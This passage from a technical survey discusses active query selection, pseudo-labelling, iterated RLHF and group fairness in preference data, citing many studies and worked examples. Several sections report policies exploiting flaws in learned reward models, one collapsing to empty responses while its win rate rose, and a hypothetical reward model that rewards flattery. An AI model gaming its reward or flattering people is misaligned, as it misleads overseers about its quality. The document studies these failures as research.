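A selection rule can also keep selecting comparisons that are no longer relevant to the policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied simulated robots that store their past behaviour in a buffer, from which a rule picks pairs of clips to label. In a simple navigation task, the pairs with the most disagreement among three reward models usually showed places that the current policy no longer visited. Labels for those pairs could improve the reward model overall but provide little guidance on what the policy should do next.

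Hu and colleagues replaced this rule with random queries from only the most recent behaviour, typically the last ten recorded runs. They also drew half of the experience for updating the policy from these runs. Their full method did much better than two existing methods with the same number of labels on six locomotion tasks, and did well on three manipulation tasks. It also included data augmentation, but the new query rule helped when they tested it separately. A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels, so there was no annotator error.

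Performance fell when 20% or 50% of the queries came from the whole buffer. This doesn't necessarily undermine the case for drawing a fixed share of queries at random, because the two kinds of random query cover different things. The buffer holds what earlier policies did, so labelling more of it can't reveal behaviour that none of them tried. Random prompts with fresh responses from the current policy would protect neglected groups of prompts without going back to abandoned behaviour. Hu and colleagues note that methods that label only fresh responses avoid the mismatch.

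### Labels the model supplies itself

To save money, a system can ask people only about pairs the model is uncertain about and use the model's own predictions, called pseudo-labels, for the rest. Suppose a kind of response won nine of its first ten comparisons, although people prefer it only 40% of the time. The model estimates a 90% preference, so the system uses pseudo-labels for further cases instead of asking people.

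| Source of further labels | Estimate after 10 more | Estimate after 90 more |
|---|---|---|
| The model's predicted winner | 19/20 = 0.95 | 99/100 = 0.99 |
| Random labels at the model's predicted rate (expected) | 18/20 = 0.90 | 90/100 = 0.90 |
| People (expected) | 13/20 = 0.65 | 45/100 = 0.45 |

Ten more human labels would be expected to include four wins and lower the estimate from 0.90 to 0.65, while ten pseudo-labels, all wins, raise it to 0.95. Pseudo-labels drawn at the model's predicted rate leave the estimate at 0.90 on average, but its standard error falls from 9.5 to 6.7 percentage points because there appear to be 20 answers instead of ten. The estimate then looks better supported even though no one has given a new answer.

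If a kind of response has a true win rate of 40%, it will win nine or more of its first ten comparisons only about once in 600 tries. But a reward model covers thousands of kinds of response, so a few such misleading starts are likely, and shorter lucky runs are far more common.

The Bayesian argument for ignoring the selection rule does not cover pseudo-labels. The software computes each pseudo-label from the existing record, so the label adds no new information about people's preferences, and counting it as a human answer makes the likelihood wrong.

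The advantage of pseudo-labels is that they can be less noisy than human labels. If 70% of people prefer a response and the model correctly predicts that most do, the pseudo-label always matches the majority's choice, while a single human label differs from it 30% of the time. Training on the pseudo-labels will then make the model overestimate how strong the preference is, but the model may learn faster which response most people prefer.

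### ADPO and what its guarantee covers

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Active Queries* (Ji, He and Gu, 2024) uses pseudo-labels in a method called active direct preference optimization (ADPO). ADPO computes the difference between the rewards that the policy implies for the two responses. If the difference is below a threshold $\Gamma$, a person labels the pair. Otherwise, the response with the higher reward counts as the winner. The paper's formula has the inequality backwards, but its text and results make the intended rule clear. The main setting is $\Gamma = 1.5$, which corresponds to a predicted preference of 82%. The response in the example, at 90%, has a reward difference of $\ln 9 \approx 2.2$, so ADPO would use a pseudo-label instead of a human label.

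The paper also has a mathematical guarantee, but it applies to a different algorithm, called APPO. It limits both the total loss from choosing worse responses and the number of human labels, to the order of

$$\frac{d^2}{\Delta} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

respectively, however many rounds the algorithm runs. Here $d$ is the number of features and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap in reward between the best response to a prompt and any worse one. The reward has to be a weighted sum of known features, and people's choices have to follow a known function of the reward difference. The gap must be above zero, and the developer needs to know its size to set the threshold. Halving the gap quadruples the limit on labels, so near-ties are expensive.

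APPO and ADPO also define confidence differently. APPO measures uncertainty by how well earlier human labels cover the features on which two responses differ, so its uncertainty shrinks as labels accumulate. Ten labels would leave considerable uncertainty by this measure, even if nine of them agreed. ADPO uses only the size of the predicted difference, which could be the same after ten labels or ten thousand. When uncertainty is low, APPO skips the update instead of training on its own predicted label. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis doesn't carry over directly to ADPO.

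The ADPO experiments used a language model with 7 billion parameters and a fixed set of about 62,000 preference pairs. The average in the table covers six benchmarks, including TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, and GSM8K, a set of school math problems.

| Training | Labels used | Average | TruthfulQA | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 0 | 57.3 | 40.4 | 27.9 |
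| ADPO, Γ = 1.0 | 16,000 | 58.1 | 48.4 | 20.4 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.3 | 24,000 | 58.6 | 47.6 | 24.4 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.5 | 32,000 | 59.0 | 45.5 | 28.5 |
| ADPO, Γ = 1.8 | 43,000 | 58.8 | 43.2 | 29.3 |
| Ordinary DPO | 62,000 | 58.7 | 41.9 | 29.7 |

At $\Gamma = 1.5$, ADPO matched ordinary DPO with about half the labels. Skipping the confident pairs instead of pseudo-labelling them gave a lower average of about 58.5, so the pseudo-labels helped. But when pseudo-labels made up most of the data, the mathematics score dropped well below that of the untrained model, while the TruthfulQA score kept rising. This could be because the model reinforced whatever it had already learned, good or bad, but the benchmarks can't confirm it. The candidate responses were fixed in advance, so the experiment doesn't cover the part of the loop where the policy generates its own.

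Systems that judge their own responses in every round have less protection. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that language models favour their own outputs and that training on their own judgements strengthens this preference.

### Experiments over several rounds

Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, ran the cycle of labelling, reward modelling and policy training four times. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the preference labels in place of people. The policy had 410 million parameters, and the learned reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round added labels for 1,000 prompts, without active selection.

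Repeating preference collection mostly helped. In the first round, a policy that moved far enough from its starting point scored below zero with the simulated labeller, because it was exploiting flaws in the learned reward. By the fourth round, policies that moved equally far still scored above zero. The gains shrank after three rounds, and some exploitation remained in every setup.

The best setup pooled the labels from all rounds and restarted the policy from the same base model each round. Part of the benefit came from the growing amount of data. Mixing old and new labels without increasing the total did only slightly better than using the newest labels alone.

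Starting each round from the previous policy was much riskier. With the same way of mixing labels, restarted policies improved every round, whereas policies that carried on from the last round exploited the reward again in the second round and never recovered, with average scores no higher than zero in the third and fourth rounds. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to the policy's responses becoming less varied. Starting from a point between the previous policy and its own starting point gave steady improvement, but the worst runs still did not recover.

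Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, found a similar difference with personality traits. They gave a language model a trait such as superstitious optimism, then ran repeated rounds of DPO in which the latest model's response was always preferred to the original model's. When each round continued training the latest model, the trait often grew stronger, in some runs to an extreme. When each round restarted from the original model, the trait mostly did not grow. The one exception combined a constant learning rate with a large dataset, and even then the trait stopped growing after the second round.

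No one judged these responses, so the experiment shows what happens when every label favours the latest model. When Roe and colleagues trained models without preference labels, on documents written by the models' predecessors, a trait grew in only 12 of 270 trials.

The choice of reference model may explain some of the drift. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) points out that iterative DPO typically uses the last round's policy as the next reference, which carries the effects of noisy labels into the next objective. Suppose people are indifferent between two responses that the original model writes equally often, but a reward model overrates one by 0.2 points. With $\tau = 0.2$, a policy tied to the original model chooses the overrated response 73% of the time. If the developer keeps the same reward model but moves the reference forward every round, the advantage compounds, and the share reaches 99% after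 five rounds.

Restarting the policy clears errors from its parameters but not from the data. If the pool includes pseudo-labels, every new policy trained on it will learn the same mistakes, so the record should mark which labels came from people.

### What fresh labels can correct

A fixed dataset can't correct an error that appears only after the policy changes. Christiano and colleagues found that queries collected only at the start of training worked poorly. Suppose a reward model overrates flattery, which the initial policy uses in 1% of its responses. Of 1,000 pairs from that policy, only about 20 contain one flattering response and one plain one, so the labels provide little information about flattery. As the policy learns to flatter, new pairs reveal the problem. Once half of its responses are flattering, about 500 pairs in 1,000 show the contrast.

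Once 99% of responses are flattering, however, the number of pairs in which only one response is flattering falls back to 20. Pairing each new response with one from the original model, as Xie and colleagues do, would keep about 980 such pairs.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, make the general case for fresh data. They define a coverage number $C$, which is large when the initial policy's responses hardly vary on features that do vary under the target policy. To estimate the target's parameters to within $\varepsilon$, a learner with only the initial policy's responses needs on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case. Online DPO needs about

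$$\max\Big(\frac{R^2}{\varepsilon^2},\; C\,\ln\frac{R}{\varepsilon}\Big)$$

where $R$ limits how far the target can be from the initial policy. With $C = 1{,}000$, $R = 4$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, that is 100,000 labels against about 3,700, leaving out constants and some other factors. The saving comes from the rounds themselves. The first batch moves the policy closer to the target, where its responses differ in more useful ways, so the next batch teaches it more.

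The proof assumes that people follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the policy can represent the target, and that labels are drawn from the true preference probabilities. With a biased labeller, the policy would converge on the labeller's preferences. The proof also requires a batch size at least roughly proportional to $C$, which can grow exponentially with $R$. The result is therefore consistent with Xie and colleagues' 134,000 rounds, because fresh data correct errors quickly once the batches include enough of the relevant responses, but may have no effect for a very long time before that.

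Coverage may not fully explain the advantage of online training. *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) reports experiments at Google DeepMind in which online methods clearly outperformed offline ones, and neither the coverage nor the quality of the offline data could explain the gap by itself. Policies trained offline were better than those trained online at telling which of two responses people preferred, but worse at writing good responses.

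Kim and colleagues also propose taking half of each batch from the current policy and half from a fixed set of responses, designed in advance to cover all the features. In theory, this method needs only two rounds and no longer depends on $C$. The fixed half can include responses that no earlier policy would have generated, unlike the old behaviour in Hu and colleagues' buffer. Building the fixed half requires a separate calculation for every prompt over all its possible responses, which is practical for a short list of candidates but not for open-ended text.

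## Which groups are over-sampled and under-sampled

New labels correct a reward model only for the prompts and people included in the collected data. A selection rule can change each group's share of that data even if it has no information about groups. It may over-sample a minority whose answers the model predicts badly, or under-sample one whose preferences the model wrongly predicts, with high confidence, to match the majority's.

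### How a group-blind rule changes group shares

A group is over-sampled when its examples give the model conflicting cues. If most waterbirds in a photo collection are over water, a classifier learns to use the background to identify them. In a photo of a waterbird on land, the bird points to one answer and the background to the other, so the classifier is unsure and an uncertainty-based rule selects the photo. *Active Learning of Robust Models* (2026) proves that in a simplified problem of this kind, the classifier is less certain about minority cases on average. *Interpretable Active Learning* (2017) calls the resulting skew uncertainty bias and warns that extra queries can themselves harm a group, for instance by bringing more scrutiny from law enforcement.

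Under-sampling a group is a case of the missed cluster effect, where the group is the cluster that selection misses. *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack* (2026) started text classifiers with examples from only one subgroup of the documents they were meant to find. Selecting the documents the classifier was least certain about then found fewer from the other subgroups than random sampling did. But on a collection of news articles, almost every selection rule found the missing subgroup, because the first few labels were enough for the classifier to learn it.

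These results all concern classification, where each case has a correct label. Preferences add a complication because groups of people can give different answers to the same question.

### Groups of prompts and groups of annotators

A reward model can distinguish a Hindi prompt from an English one, or a medical question from a recipe, but it usually has no information about the annotators. Prompt groups and annotator groups are still connected. Over-sampling Hindi prompts brings in more judgments from Hindi speakers, since other annotators can't judge them. Over-sampling a topic may leave the mix of annotators unchanged but increase the effect of their differences.

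Suppose that on 80% of the prompts in a pool, the agreed prompts, everyone prefers the more detailed response 90% of the time. On the other 20%, the contested prompts, people in group A prefer detail 70% of the time and people in group B only 20%. If each group supplies half of the annotators, the pooled rate on contested prompts is 45%. A pooled model predicts close to an even split on these prompts, so utility balance concentrates on them. Suppose they make up 80% of the chosen queries.

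| Group A's share of annotators | Rate on contested prompts | Rate over random queries | Rate over chosen queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.45 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.65 | 0.85 | 0.70 |

Raising group A's share from 50% to 90% changes the overall rate by 4 points with random queries and by 16 points with actively selected ones. A model with a separate rate for each kind of prompt avoids the error caused by the mix of prompts, but its rate on contested prompts still depends on who answered.

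When the groups are the same size, an answer to a contested prompt has 0.99 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the annotator's group would reduce this to 0.80 bits on average, but collecting more answers without knowing the group would not. Selection by expected information gain can eventually stop choosing the prompt because the pooled model attributes the split to noise, even though the model has not learned that the groups differ. *ACTOR* (2023) gives each annotator a separate output head in a classifier, which estimated uncertainty much better than a single shared head.

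Contested prompts don't always reflect a conflict of values. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, traced most disagreements in preference datasets to causes such as vague requests and response style. The rule can also miss a serious conflict. If group A makes up 90% of annotators and prefers detail 95% of the time on some prompt, while group B prefers it 20% of the time, the pooled rate is 87.5%. That is almost as lopsided as the rate on the agreed prompts, so the rule will not select this prompt.

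### Whether active selection narrows gaps between groups

Branchaud-Charron, Atighehchian and colleagues (2021), in *Can Active Learning Preemptively Mitigate Fairness Issues?*, tested a group-blind rule on synthetic images of the letters "a" and "d" in red or blue. In one problem, one colour was rare. In the other, each letter appeared mostly in its own colour, so colour was a misleading clue. The table gives results after labelling 10% of the images. The gap is the percentage-point difference in accuracy between the two colours on a balanced test set.

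| Selection rule | Gap, rare colour | Accuracy, rare colour | Gap, misleading colour | Accuracy, misleading colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.7 | 88.5% | 10.7 | 87.2% |
| Random, balanced by colour | 2.4 | 90.7% | 10.3 | 86.9% |
| BALD | 2.1 | 94.1% | 3.6 | 91.7% |
| BALD, with training to ignore colour | 0.7 | 93.4% | 2.2 | 92.3% |

BALD, the expected information gain rule, narrowed both gaps without using colour to define groups. Balancing the colours hardly helped in the second problem, probably because the scarce cases were unusual combinations of letter and colour, which balancing the colours alone doesn't add.

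The experiment used only three random seeds and deliberately excluded labelling errors and ambiguous images. It shows that a rule can find a neglected group when the group is visible in the input and its labels are clear, but preference data often have neither feature.

In *Fair Active Learning*, Anahideh, Asudeh and Thirumuruganathan (2020) found that picking the most uncertain cases to label was about as unfair as random sampling, even when they combined it with a training method designed for fairness. They trained logistic regression to predict reoffending in 5,875 criminal records, with race as the sensitive attribute, and income in 45,222 census records, with sex as the sensitive attribute. Each run began with six labels and ended at 200, and they averaged the results over 30 random splits of the data.

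Their own rule scores a candidate $q$ by

$$\alpha\,H(q) + (1-\alpha)\big(F_{t-1}-\mathbb{E}[F_t\mid q]\big)$$

where $H$ is the uncertainty about its label, $F$ is the unfairness of the classifier, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two. The label is unknown in advance, so the software retrains the classifier for each possible label and averages the results. At $\alpha = 0.6$, this substantially reduced unfairness with similar accuracy. A faster version first shortlists the most uncertain cases, then picks the one expected to reduce unfairness most.

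The two studies measured different things, which may partly explain why they disagree. Branchaud-Charron and colleagues compared accuracy between groups, whereas Anahideh and colleagues mainly measured whether predictions depended on group membership. The second measure is a poor fit for preferences because, if two groups want different responses, a model that predicts the same preference for both will be wrong about at least one.

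Developers can also choose which measure the selection rule targets. *Falcon* (2024) allows this for several definitions of group fairness in classification. But measures that depend on true labels can only be estimated from labelled data, so Anahideh and colleagues set aside a random labelled subset.

### Sampling from the worst-off group

A developer who knows each case's group can request more data from the group with the highest loss. Abernethy, Awasthi and colleagues (2020), in *Active Sampling for Min-Max Fairness*, measure each group's loss on a separate comparison set, draw a case from the worst-off group, update the model slightly and repeat. For models with a convex loss, such as logistic regression, they prove that the worst-off group's loss approaches the lowest achievable level, apart from error due to the comparison set's limited size. In their experiments, the worst-off group's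 loss fell while other groups' losses typically rose.

A purely greedy version can get stuck if a small early sample makes a difficult group look easy. Shekhar, Fields and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Sampling for Minimax Fair Classification*, therefore add a bonus for groups with little data. A practical version of their score for group $g$ is

$$U(g)=\hat L_g+\frac{c}{\sqrt{N_g}}$$

where $\hat L_g$ is its measured loss, $N_g$ the number of samples from it and $c$ the size of the bonus. Each round draws data for both training and measuring loss, so half of the labels go to measurement. The table gives accuracy for the worst-off group.

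| Task | With bonus | Greedy | Equal shares | Natural shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sex from face photos, by ethnicity | 94.6% | 94.6% | 91.9% | 93.3% |
| Clothing, by pair of similar items | 93.6% | 92.4% | 89.3% | 89.3% |
| Objects and animals, by pair of classes | 74.3% | 74.2% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Income, by race and sex | 80.1% | 80.0% | 79.8% | 79.7% |

The gains were clear for images but negligible for income. The worst-off group in the income data was white men, who made up 63% of the records, so a worst-group rule doesn't necessarily favour a minority. Logistic regression had also nearly reached its best possible accuracy for them, so more records could not help much.

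Such a group can take up the budget indefinitely. In a simulation designed to show this, Shekhar and colleagues added a term that favours groups whose accuracy is still improving. The worst-off group did about as well as before, while the other group's accuracy rose by 4 points.

In preference data, a group's high loss may reflect only disagreement among its members, which more labels can't remove. A better rule would compare each group's loss with the lowest loss achievable for that group, but estimating that minimum requires repeated judgements of the same queries.

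### Choosing who answers

Many methods for choosing annotators look for reliability instead of balance. Freedman, Svegliato and Wray (2023), in *Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning*, model differences in annotators' rationality, expertise and cost. *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) chooses conversations and annotators together to make the estimated reward as accurate as possible. A common version of the Bradley-Terry model, which Liu and colleagues describe, gives annotator $j$ a consistency parameter $\beta_j$:

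$$P_j(A\succ B)=\sigma\big(\beta_j(r_A-r_B)\big)$$

For a close pair, an annotator who is twice as consistent as another provides four times as much information about the reward difference. But the model has one reward function for everyone. If someone consistently prefers the responses that the majority rejects, and $\beta_j$ can't be negative, the best fit is $\beta_j=0$, the same value as for a person who answers at random. The rule would then stop selecting the annotator with the minority preference.

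*Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation* (2025) argues that active learning needs a separate step for choosing the annotator, who might represent a minority. In van der Meer, Falk and colleagues' *Annotator-Centric Active Learning for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2024), one rule picks the available annotator whose past labels least resemble the others'. One of their datasets had 990 chatbot conversations, and about 73 people judged whether a response in each was safe. The researchers measured the distance between the predicted and actual distributions of answers. For the worst-off tenth of annotators, the distance fell from 0.453 with randomly chosen annotators to 0.370 with this rule. For everyone's answers together, it rose from 0.100 to 0.142.

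The rule had overcorrected. Near the end of collection, the chosen labels showed about the right amount of disagreement for only 17% of conversations, compared with 64% under random choice. On two datasets with only three or four annotators per item, choosing annotators made little difference. All the experiments used classification tasks and simulated collection with existing labels.

Newer work directly addresses preference collection for language models. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (2026) divides a shared feedback budget among personas according to stated welfare priorities. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) uses sortition, which selects citizens' panels by lottery. It either trains on preferences from a panel that meets demographic quotas or weights every annotator by their chance of being selected for such a panel.

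Recruiting a balanced group of annotators doesn't help if the responses leave out what a group wants. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) surveyed nationally representative samples in five countries, 15,000 people in total. They asked people to choose among responses expressing different values, and compared those choices with what 21 language models wrote for the same prompts. The models' English responses matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, only 15% of sets of four responses included one with traditional values.

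Asking one model to write four responses with diverse values raised that figure to 60%. In training experiments, an LLM judge labelled the responses according to a chosen value. Models fine-tuned on ordinary responses expressed that value better than the original models only about half the time, while models fine-tuned on the diverse responses did so about 70% to 90% of the time. Zhang and colleagues used this prompting method to build a dataset of 233,319 human comparisons, with subsets balanced by age, gender and ethnicity.

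### Population shares, equal shares or the worst-off group

None of these methods can determine how much each group should count. In the example with groups A and B, suppose A makes up 90% of the population and the developer must use one preference rate for the contested prompts. The table shows three possible targets, with the log loss for each group.

| Target | Weight on A and B | Learned rate | Reward advantage of detail | Loss for A | Loss for B |
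|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Population shares | 90/10 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.93 |
| Equal shares | 50/50 | 0.45 | −0.20 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Lowest loss for the worst-off group | 60/40 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.69 |

The same people, answering honestly, can produce a model that favours detail, brevity or neither, depending on how much weight each group gets. More data would not settle which model is right, because that depends on values.

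Population shares count each person equally and give the lowest average loss across the population. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) also argues that if annotators have the authority to decide how a model should behave, that authority comes from being a representative sample. This argument for population shares is weaker if the annotators' job is to apply the developer's own standard or report facts, where expertise may matter more. However, population shares let a large group outvote a small one on every question where they differ.

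Equal shares prevent that and treat groups as communities with an equal say. They suit a developer who wants to learn each group's preferences well, perhaps to build a separate model for each. But the result depends on how the developer defines the groups. Splitting group A into two groups with identical preferences would raise its total weight from a half to two-thirds.

The case for prioritising the worst-off group draws on John Rawls's principle that a fair society does as well as possible by its worst-off members. Abernethy and colleagues add that equalising losses can make a model worse for some people without helping anyone, whereas under their target one group may do worse only if this helps the worst-off. They acknowledge that one difficult group can dominate, and suggest drawing some of the data from the whole population. They also warn that the approach assumes accurate labels,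 so it can reproduce prejudice in the data.

The shares of answers collected from each group don't have to match the target shares. A developer could collect 50 answers from each group and then use weights of 1.8 for A and 0.2 for B to restore the population shares. The effective sample size for the population average would fall from 100 to 61, but group B's rate would be estimated from 50 answers instead of about ten. A developer who has only the pooled answers can't reweight them this way.

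## Cases where active selection did no better than random sampling

A reward model trained on data with the wrong share of each group can still be good, so skewed data don't explain every case where active selection fails to beat random sampling. The model's uncertainty estimates may be too poor to find useful queries, people's answers may be too noisy, the batches may be full of near-duplicates, or the pool may be so informative that random queries work almost as well. But a tie with random sampling doesn't rule out sampling bias, because the harm from unrepresentative queries can cancel the benefit of more informative answers.

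### Telling the explanations apart

The comparison is fair only if the developer tests both models on the same randomly drawn queries, since actively selected queries are usually harder. With a fair test, the developer can check each explanation separately.

| Possible cause | Test | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | Reweight the chosen answers to match the target | The model catches up with random sampling or overtakes it |
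| Weak uncertainty estimates | Compare stated uncertainty with the model's errors where the true preference rates are known | The two are hardly related |
| Noisy labels | Repeat both trials with labels from a program that knows the true reward | Active selection pulls ahead |
| An already informative pool | Swap in other selection rules, then add uninformative queries to the pool | No rule wins until the pool gets worse |
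| Redundant batches | Use smaller batches, or a rule that avoids near-copies | Active selection pulls ahead |

Comparing accuracy by prompt type also helps show whether the mix of selected prompts caused the loss. Suppose active selection makes a model 2 points more accurate than random sampling does on contested prompts and 3 points less accurate on ordinary ones. If 80% of the target prompts are ordinary, overall accuracy is 0.8 × 3 − 0.2 × 2 = 2 points lower, and the drop comes entirely from the prompts that the selection rule undersampled. If the model were instead 2 points worse on both kinds, the mix of prompts would be an unlikely cause.

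Reweighting is an inconclusive test because large weights add noise, and it is impossible if the selection rule always took the top-scoring query. A control group with the same mix of prompts avoids both problems. In the earlier example, the developer would draw 20% ordinary and 80% contested prompts, at random within each kind, and train a third model on them. If the third model does as badly as the actively trained one, the mix probably caused the poor performance.

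*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) describes a similar control for DPO. One group contains the prompts with the highest disagreement among several judges, and another is a random draw of the same size. A third group matches the first group's initial reward scores but is not selected for disagreement, to test whether disagreement matters or whether any equally difficult prompts would work as well. The pilot results include only the random comparison.

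A developer can test for adaptive dependence by asking the chosen queries again and training only on the new answers. The main algorithm in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* includes this step because its confidence bounds don't hold if earlier answers influenced the choice of queries. This means people answer every query from the main rounds twice.

### Robots and games

Christiano and colleagues had mixed results with active selection in 2017. Their software generated ten times as many pairs of clips as people would see, and kept those on which three reward predictors disagreed most. They compared this method with choosing pairs at random, using 700 labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. On some tasks, selecting by disagreement led to worse performance than random selection. Gleave and Irving (2022) write in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language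 Reward Models* that it helped on around three quarters of the tasks.

A program that knew the true reward supplied the labels for these comparisons, so human error can't explain why active selection did worse than random sampling. Christiano and colleagues called their selection rule a crude approximation but did not test why it failed. Sampling bias is a plausible cause, since Hu and colleagues later found that selecting by disagreement often picks behaviour the policy no longer produces. Another possible cause is that three predictors may give a poor estimate of uncertainty.

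Another comparison by Christiano and colleagues gives clearer evidence of a mismatch. When they collected queries only at the start of training, the Pong policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced extremely long rallies. They attribute this to the policy's behaviour changing during training, so that the predictor learned only part of the true reward from the early clips. The problem came from the timing of the queries rather than from how the rule ranked them.

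Later robot experiments also had mixed results. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that selecting queries by disagreement helped in some tasks, especially opening a drawer, and made no difference in others. In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2023), selecting by disagreement beat random queries on a simulated running robot, but its advantage was smaller when training began with 25 or 100 labels than when it began with 50. The paper suggests that 25 labels are too few to train a useful ensemble, while 100 are already enough for a good reward model. Weak uncertainty estimates could therefore limit the method early on, and a lack of room for improvement could limit it later.

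*LEMUR* (2026) reports only a modest gain from picking the most uncertain pairs out of ten times as many candidates. Random queries achieved most of the possible performance, and the amount of behaviour shown in each query mattered much more than which clips the query contained.

### Weak uncertainty estimates in summarisation

Gleave and Irving tested three active selection rules on the comparisons of Reddit summaries that Melo and colleagues later used for BAL-PM, and none did significantly better than random sampling over five runs. Their reward models had 417 million parameters. For each of 4,096 labels, the software drew 16 comparisons at random and kept the one with the highest score. One rule scored comparisons by total uncertainty, another by the variance of the ensemble's predictions, and the third used Thompson sampling.

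Keeping the best of 16 is strong selection, since half of the picks will come from roughly the top 4% of scores. If this had skewed the data harmfully, accuracy on the ordinary test set should have fallen. It did not fall significantly under any of the rules, either on that test set or on a separate one of news summaries. A small harm could still have cancelled a small benefit.

Gleave and Irving considered three explanations for why active selection did no better than random sampling: poor uncertainty estimates, a poor way of turning those estimates into scores, and a pool where every comparison was about equally informative. To test the first, they trained a model on all the human labels and treated its predictions as the true preference rates. They then trained new ensembles on labels drawn from those rates. This let them measure each ensemble's error on every comparison and check whether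 its members disagreed more where the error was larger.

The rank correlation between disagreement and error was weak, at about 0.25 with three ensemble members and at most 0.36 with 42. The higher figure corresponds to about 13% of the variation in error. Yet the ensemble's overall probabilities were well calibrated, so good calibration does not guarantee that a model can be used to identify the queries where more data would help.

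The researchers suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained language model. Selecting by total uncertainty probably also favoured noisy comparisons. Redundancy among the selected comparisons is a less likely cause, since each was chosen from a fresh random set of 16. Some comparisons in the pool were more informative than others, because BAL-PM later saved about a third of the labels on the same data, though with much larger language models.

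### Online DPO with small language models

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test with four language models of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters, trained using online DPO with automated judges in place of people. The prompts came from Anthropic's harmlessness and helpfulness datasets and from UltraFeedback, an instruction-following dataset. The judges ranged from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to OpenAI's GPT-5. Each setting had three runs of 625 training steps.

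The active rule worked in two stages. It first kept the prompts on which the policy's responses had the highest entropy:

$$H(x)\approx-\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M}\log\pi\big(y^{(m)}\mid x\big)$$

where $M$ is the number of responses that the policy wrote to prompt $x$. From those prompts, it took the pairs with the largest gap between the rewards that the policy implied for the two responses. The second stage therefore favours pairs with a confident prediction, the opposite of utility balance.

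Oh and colleagues measured how often the judge preferred the trained policy to the starting one (the win rate) and how accuracy changed on seven general benchmarks. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The table shows seven of the 27 comparisons, averaged over the three runs.

| Task and judge | Policy | Win rate, random | Win rate, active | Accuracy change, random | Accuracy change, active |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
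| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, DeBERTa | Gemma-2B | 78.9% | 97.4% | −12.4 | −0.4 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Helpfulness, Skywork | Llama-3.2-3B | 92.5% | 72.0% | −1.6 | −0.4 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |
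| Instructions, Skywork | Qwen3-1.7B | 42.6% | 61.5% | −9.4 | −9.5 |

Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 of the 27 cases, and active selection in ten. Many of the gaps were small compared with the variation between runs. Each round of selection and training took 181 seconds with the active rule and 9 seconds without it. The extra time matters most when a program supplies the labels. Gleave and Irving assume that a person needs five minutes for one comparison, so three minutes of computing could be worthwhile if it saved some human labels.

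Active selection helped most clearly with Gemma-2B on harmlessness, where random selection sometimes led to a collapse in the policy's general abilities. The win rate could be high despite such a collapse. In one example with the Beaver judge, Gemma-2B's average response length fell from 206 characters to zero while its win rate rose above 70%.

The evidence that active selection prevents collapses is weak. With three runs per setting, one collapsed run and two normal ones would account for an average loss of 9.6 points with a standard deviation of 15.9. Accuracy fell by more than 9 points on average in six settings under random selection and in three under active selection. The three under active selection were all on the instruction task, so the protection seen with Gemma-2B on harmlessness did not extend to every task.

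Oh and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit from active selection to the models' strong pretraining and to a pool of responses that was already informative because the current policy had just generated them. This could explain a tie, but not why random selection won all six comparisons with the GPT-5 judges, by 3 to 19 points.

Either stage of the rule could have caused these losses. The entropy formula sums the surprise of every token, so it tends to favour prompts that invite long answers. If each token has a probability of 0.8, a 50-token response contributes 11 to the sum and a 200-token response contributes 45. The selected prompts may therefore not match the target mix, which would be sampling bias. The second stage may instead have picked pairs whose outcome the policy already predicted correctly, which would be a weakness in the rule.

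Oh and colleagues did not test either possibility. A developer could tell them apart by choosing the prompts actively and the pairs at random, then doing the reverse. The study covers only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, so it doesn't show that other rules would fail or that larger models would behave the same.

### Trials that active selection won

Random sampling can also fail. Das, Chakraborty and colleagues (2024), in *Active Preference Optimization for Sample Efficient RLHF*, construct a case with $N$ prompts, of which one is unlike the rest. Each prompt has a better and a worse response, and the features of the two differ by

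$$z_{\text{common}}=(1,\,0),\qquad z_{\text{rare}}=\Big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big),\qquad \theta^\star=\alpha\Big(\tfrac12,\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\Big)$$

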